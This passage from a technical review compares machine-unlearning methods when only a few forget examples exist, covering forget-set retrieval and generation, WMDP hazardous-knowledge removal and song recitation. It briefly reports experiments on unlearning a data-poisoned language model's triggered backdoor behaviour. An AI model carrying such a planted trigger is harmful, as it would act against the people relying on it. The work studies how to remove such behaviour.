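A convex model wouldn't make SSD safe either, because the theorem limits how far away the retrained model is, not how far a method moves the weights. VRU scales the forget gradient by r/(1 − r), so five photographs have very little effect on each step. SSD compares two averages, so an average over five photographs counts as much as one over 5,000. Because SSD uses a threshold, a small error in the ratio of these averages can then change a weight a lot. With α = 8 and λ = 1, a weight with a ratio of 7.9 is unchanged, while one with a ratio of 8.1 shrinks to about an eighth of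 its size.

The theorem also doesn't help when a developer has five photographs and wants the model to forget every cat. The relevant r is then the target's share of the training data, which is 10% however few photographs the developer has. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) accounts for the number of examples supplied, but it assumes far more forget examples than model parameters. Five photographs wouldn't meet that condition even for a linear classifier on 512 features.

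### Testing three explanations for the conflict

RMU worked with only six documents on WMDP, so the studies can't be reconciled by saying that 5% of a large forget set is still a lot of documents. But a document can contain hundreds of tokens, and RMU calculates an error for each, whereas a photograph gives the last layer of ResNet-18 only one set of activations. Six documents might therefore carry more information than five photographs. The keyword experiment is some evidence against this, because most of the forgetting remained when Pal and colleagues reduced the documents to technical terms. They didn't compare subsets with equal numbers of tokens, so the question remains open.

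Redundant targets are a better explanation. Random subsets did about as well as carefully chosen ones on WMDP, degraded documents worked almost as well as clean ones, and gradient ascent suppressed facts that UPCORE had left out. Pal and colleagues suspect that the effect would shrink if the forget examples were independent, but they didn't test this. Variety probably matters more than independence, since documents drawn independently from one narrow subject would still share most of their vocabulary.

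The choice of examples matters more when the target is less uniform. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested five methods with 236 forget examples each and compared ordinary forget sets with ones that included supporting facts. Including supporting facts raised the forgetting score by 0.033 to 0.167, but the models also lost some other knowledge in every case.

However, a few examples may not be enough even when they are redundant. The poisoned examples in Zhao, Lin and Zhao's experiment all taught the same behaviour, yet every method in their size test removed more of it with 80 examples than with ten. UnAct suppressed a CIFAR-10 class with five images, so the class must be fairly redundant too, but SSD failed with the same number.

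That contrast supports the third explanation, that the studies disagree because they used different methods. Zhao, Lin and Zhao offer similar evidence for language models. In one comparison, gradient ascent reduced the rate of triggered answers to 0.25, while a method called Fisher Unlearn left it at 0.83, almost the same as the poisoned model's rate. Its name suggests that it uses the same importance statistic as SSD. Pal, Wang, Patil and their colleagues didn't test any method that shrinks weights according to a threshold, so their results can't show that SSD would work with few examples.

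The method alone can't explain the different results, because NPO succeeded with 30 WMDP documents but failed with 132 questions about Harry Potter, where CALIBURN succeeded. The model can also matter. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) used the same search procedure to build forget sets for 50 songs and books, then applied the same unlearning method, SimNPO, to several models. The number of passages the model could recite fell by 43.1% in OLMo-3-32B but by only 1.0% in OLMo-3-7B. None of these studies ran SSD on 30 WMDP documents or RMU on five photographs, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the task.

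## Can missing forget examples be retrieved or generated?

If five photographs are too few for an unlearning method, the developer can try to enlarge the forget set first. One way is to generate substitutes from the trained model, which holds some information about its training data. Another is to search the training data, or a similar collection, for examples that resemble the five.

Retrieving or generating more forget examples makes sense only when the forget set is a sample of a larger target. If a photographer wants her five cat pictures removed, adding other cat pictures to the forget set would delete data that nobody asked to have removed.

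### Generating images from the model

*Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* describes an early version of the first idea. In one test case, the goal was to make a classifier forget crossed sevens (7s written with a bar through them) while still recognising plain ones, using only the classifier and some images of crossed sevens.

The method first trains a generator, a second network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image. It can't compare these images with the training data, so it relies on indirect evidence. The classifier should confidently label a generated 4 as a 4, and small changes such as rotating the image should not alter its answer. The activations should also match the averages and variances that the classifier saved during training. For an extra class of target-like images, the average activations should match those of the supplied crossed sevens. The method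 doesn't use the variance of the supplied images because a few examples are too few to estimate it reliably.

The method then discards generated images that the classifier is unsure about and measures how far each remaining image is from the supplied crossed sevens in the network's last hidden layer. It sorts these distances and looks for a sharp bend to use as the boundary between target-like images and the rest.

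Finally, the method relabels the target-like images and retrains the classifier on the generated data. The new label can be the correct class if the originals were mislabelled, or the output of an untrained network if the aim is privacy. In the version below, the classifier learns only that target-like images are not sevens, so the ideal forget accuracy is zero.

| Crossed sevens supplied | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
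|---|---|---|
| All | 2.04 ± 0.61 | 98.45 |
| 30% | 3.80 ± 1.20 | 98.39 |
| 10% | 4.96 ± 2.21 | 98.48 |
| 3% | 11.68 ± 0.52 | 98.08 |
| One image | 20.44 ± 0.89 | 98.76 |

Forget accuracy was 98.54% before unlearning, so unlearning with even one image removed most of the classifier's ability to recognise crossed sevens. But forget accuracy was still ten times as high with one image as with all of them. The paper attributes this difference to the filter, which missed many of the generated crossed sevens when it had few examples for comparison. The missed images then went into the data to keep, which trained the classifier to label crossed sevens as 7s.

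A model retrained without any crossed sevens still labelled 74.45% of them as 7, because it had learned from plain ones, so a forget accuracy of zero does not match retraining. Another version of the method aims to match the retrained model, and its forget accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of images. It was 81.46% ± 20.1 with every crossed seven and 76.78% ± 1.58 with one, so the spread was wider with more images. Retraining is also an unstable reference, because a retrained model's predictions for crossed sevens could swing from one epoch to the next.

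The method removed whole classes more easily. When it removed trucks from a CIFAR-10 classifier, forget accuracy was 2.3% with either 150 truck images or all 5,000. Retain accuracy fell by about three points in both cases, so the loss probably came from the quality of the generated images rather than the sample size.

### Generating the data to keep

Generated data can also replace missing images of the classes the model should retain. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, assume that the developer has plenty of images of the unwanted class but none of the other classes. Like their earlier null-space method, this one blocks weight changes along the directions that the retained classes use, but it estimates those directions from altered forget images.

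The method adds a little noise to each forget image to make the classifier misclassify it as the class it had ranked second. For example, the classifier might now label a cat image as a dog, even though a person would still see a cat. The method uses these adversarial images to estimate which directions to protect for each class.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, unlearning with random labels reduced retain accuracy from 95.52% to 80.41%. When Chen and colleagues protected the estimated directions, retain accuracy was 95.01%. When they protected randomly chosen directions instead, it fell to 59.08%, so the adversarial images carried useful information about the missing classes. On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy moved closer to the original model's as the number of adversarial images per class grew, and Chen and colleagues consider 100 per class enough.

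A developer with five cat photographs could not make that many adversarial images. The method produces one from each forget image, so the developer would get at most five, and the model might classify all of them as dogs. Making one image per photograph for each of the nine other classes would give 45, but these would still be variations on the same five photographs.

### Retrieving examples by their gradients

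A developer who still has the training data can search it for examples that push the model's weights in the same direction as the unwanted ones. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents RASLIK, which builds the forget set from training examples whose gradients are most similar to the gradient of the unwanted output, and the retain set from those whose gradients are most opposed to it.

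In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) argue that ranking examples one by one can fill the forget set with near-duplicates. Their method begins with 10 or 20 examples of the unwanted behaviour. They call these "seeds", but I use "starting examples" to avoid confusion with random seeds.

GRACE averages the gradients of the starting examples into a single direction, g. It ranks the training data by cosine similarity to g and keeps the top few hundred examples as candidates. It then picks candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one that best explains the part of g not covered by earlier picks. Only positive contributions count, so an example can't enter the forget set just to cancel out another.

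To choose a retain set, GRACE takes the gradient h of each remaining example and removes the part that lies along g:

h − (h·g / ‖g‖²) × g

It groups the results into clusters and picks representatives from each, so that one common type of data doesn't dominate.

To test retrieval, Bushipaka and colleagues hid 100 examples about Harry Potter among about 15,000 general instructions, and 200 WMDP biology questions among 20,000 medical ones. Each method received 10 of the Harry Potter examples or 20 of the biology questions and had to find the rest. The table shows the percentage each method found.

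| Search method | Harry Potter, Llama | Biology, Llama | Harry Potter, Qwen | Biology, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 47.7 | 55.6 | 47.7 | 55.6 |
| RASLIK | 28.9 | 61.7 | 15.6 | 81.1 |
| GRACE | 46.7 | 82.2 | 43.3 | 87.8 |

GRACE did best on the biology questions, which resemble the medical data around them. On Harry Potter, text similarity did slightly better, possibly because the books have a distinctive vocabulary.

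With Llama, GRACE found only 42 of the 90 missing Harry Potter examples. Because it always filled the forget set to 100 examples, the other 48 it added were ordinary instructions that the model was supposed to keep.

These mistakes hardly show in the forgetting scores, which were between 0.93 and 1.00 for every search method, unlearning method and dataset in the main tests. The score measures only whether the model has stopped giving the recorded answers, so a ruined model also scores well. When gradient ascent with retain data used the sets chosen by text similarity, Llama scored a perfect 1.00 for forgetting biology, but its utility fell from 0.68 to 0.18, compared with 0.49 when using GRACE's sets.

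Much of GRACE's advantage seems to come from its retain set. With SimNPO on the biology data, GRACE's utility was 0.57. Replacing its forget set with RASLIK's lowered this to 0.55, and replacing its retain set lowered it to 0.51.

None of these comparisons included unlearning on the starting examples alone. Pal and colleagues needed only a few WMDP documents to remove biology knowledge, so 20 questions might have been enough without any retrieval.

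### Searching for song lyrics

Jha and colleagues set a harder retrieval task in CleanSlate, their benchmark of 4,616 songs and 50 books. The developer is given the texts of about 50 works that a model should stop reciting and has to find where they appear in the training data. Those appearances can be widely scattered. For example, parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training corpus, and the lyrics also appear on the web in a code file and a food review.

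A passage counts as recitable if the model, given 100 characters of a work, assigns at least a 0.1% probability to the exact next 100 characters. The table compares forget sets built by keyword search with sets built from the test passages themselves. Using the test passages isn't practical, but it shows what happens when the right passages don't have to be found. The figures are averages over three models, and the last column shows the average change across six tests of general ability.

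| Forget set | Method | Requested passages removed (%) | Other passages removed (%) | General ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5 | 18.7 | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2 | 83.5 | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8 | 35.5 | −12.7 |
| Test passages | SimNPO | 100.0 | 84.9 | −5.1 |
| Test passages | UNDIAL | 100.0 | 84.1 | +0.1 |
| Test passages | RMU | 67.5 | 66.1 | −5.9 |

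Jha and colleagues reported in their ICML abstract that simple text matching often led to weak suppression, but their full results show that this depends on the unlearning method. UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with lower scores for the recorded words, removed nearly everything using the same keyword-search results that failed with SimNPO. Some of the gap may be because UNDIAL trained for two epochs and SimNPO for one.

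No combination was selective. Even when every forget example came from a requested work, SimNPO and UNDIAL removed about 84% of the recitable passages from works that nobody had asked to suppress, so finding the right text is not enough. Jha and colleagues suspect the damage spreads because different works rely on shared training text. One recent song, for example, quotes a poem from 1910. The retain data could also be responsible, since it was Wikipedia text in every experiment and so did nothing specific to protect other songs.

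The damage to general ability also depended on the method. With the test passages as the forget set, SimNPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a reasoning benchmark by 37.6 points, while UNDIAL lowered it by 0.4.

### Forgetting what the model never learned

An enlarged forget set can also include facts that the model doesn't know. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested the effect on 20 of TOFU's fictional authors. The first forget set contained five of the ten facts that the model had learned about each author. The second added five facts per author that the model had never seen. The table shows the probability of the recorded answers before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

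| Facts | Before | Request covers known facts only | Request adds unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but not requested, same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

When the request covered only known facts, forgetting did not spread to the missing facts about the same authors. The probability of the missing facts fell about as much as the probability of facts about other authors, which reflects general damage. Patil and colleagues did see forgetting spread within a topic, but the invented details of one author's life may have less in common than facts about a real subject.

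Adding the unknown facts barely improved forgetting and did much more damage to the facts the model should have kept. Kim and colleagues traced this to the gradients from unknown facts, which overlapped far more with the gradients of the retained data than the gradients from known facts did.

Another likely reason is that gradient ascent makes the strongest updates on low-probability answers, so facts the model never learned get some of the strongest updates from the start. NPO has the same problem at first, but CALIBURN's weighting should reduce it.

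Kim and colleagues instead build the forget set from the model's own answers. Their method, CONFS, takes only a person's name as input. It prompts the model for facts about the person, splits the answers into single claims, asks follow-up questions, and drops claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently.

Gradient ascent on the CONFS questions reduced the probability of the target answers from 0.990 to 0.372, compared with a reduction to 0.303 using the original benchmark data. But 54% of the facts in the CONFS set had still never been in the training data. The share was 91% when a model simply wrote questions and answers from memory, and that set raised the error on retained data by 3.53, compared with 0.11 for CONFS. A consistency check can't catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time. Kim and colleagues accept this because they want to remove whatever the model would tell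 a user, true or not.

### How much depends on the starting examples?

Enlarging a forget set doesn't remove the sampling error in the few examples that guided the search. Suppose each example's gradient is a shared direction of length 1 plus independent noise of length s. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between the average of n gradients and the shared direction is about

1/√(1 + s²/n)

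If s is 5, the similarity is 0.41 with five examples, 0.53 with ten and 0.89 with 100. A search starting from ten examples would therefore rank the training data by a direction only loosely related to the target.

The error can also be systematic. If all five cat photographs show cats on sofas, their average gradient partly reflects sofas, and the search may return photographs of dogs on sofas. The larger forget set might prevent the collapse that SSD suffers with five images, but the method would more consistently forget the wrong content. Bushipaka and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE needs starting examples with a reasonably coherent direction, and they suggest splitting a varied request into several narrower ones.

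None of these studies clearly measured how much the results change with the choice of starting examples. The standard deviations that Bushipaka and colleagues give for GRACE's utility describe the difference between the two datasets. Liu and colleagues report that randomisation makes RASLIK's selections less variable, but the randomisation applies to the compressed gradients used in the search, not to the choice of unwanted outputs that start it.

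*Few-Shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* reports a spread over five "random instances" but doesn't explain what varied between them. With one image supplied, the spread was only 0.89 points. Five different crossed sevens would probably give more varied results, so all five runs may have used the same image.
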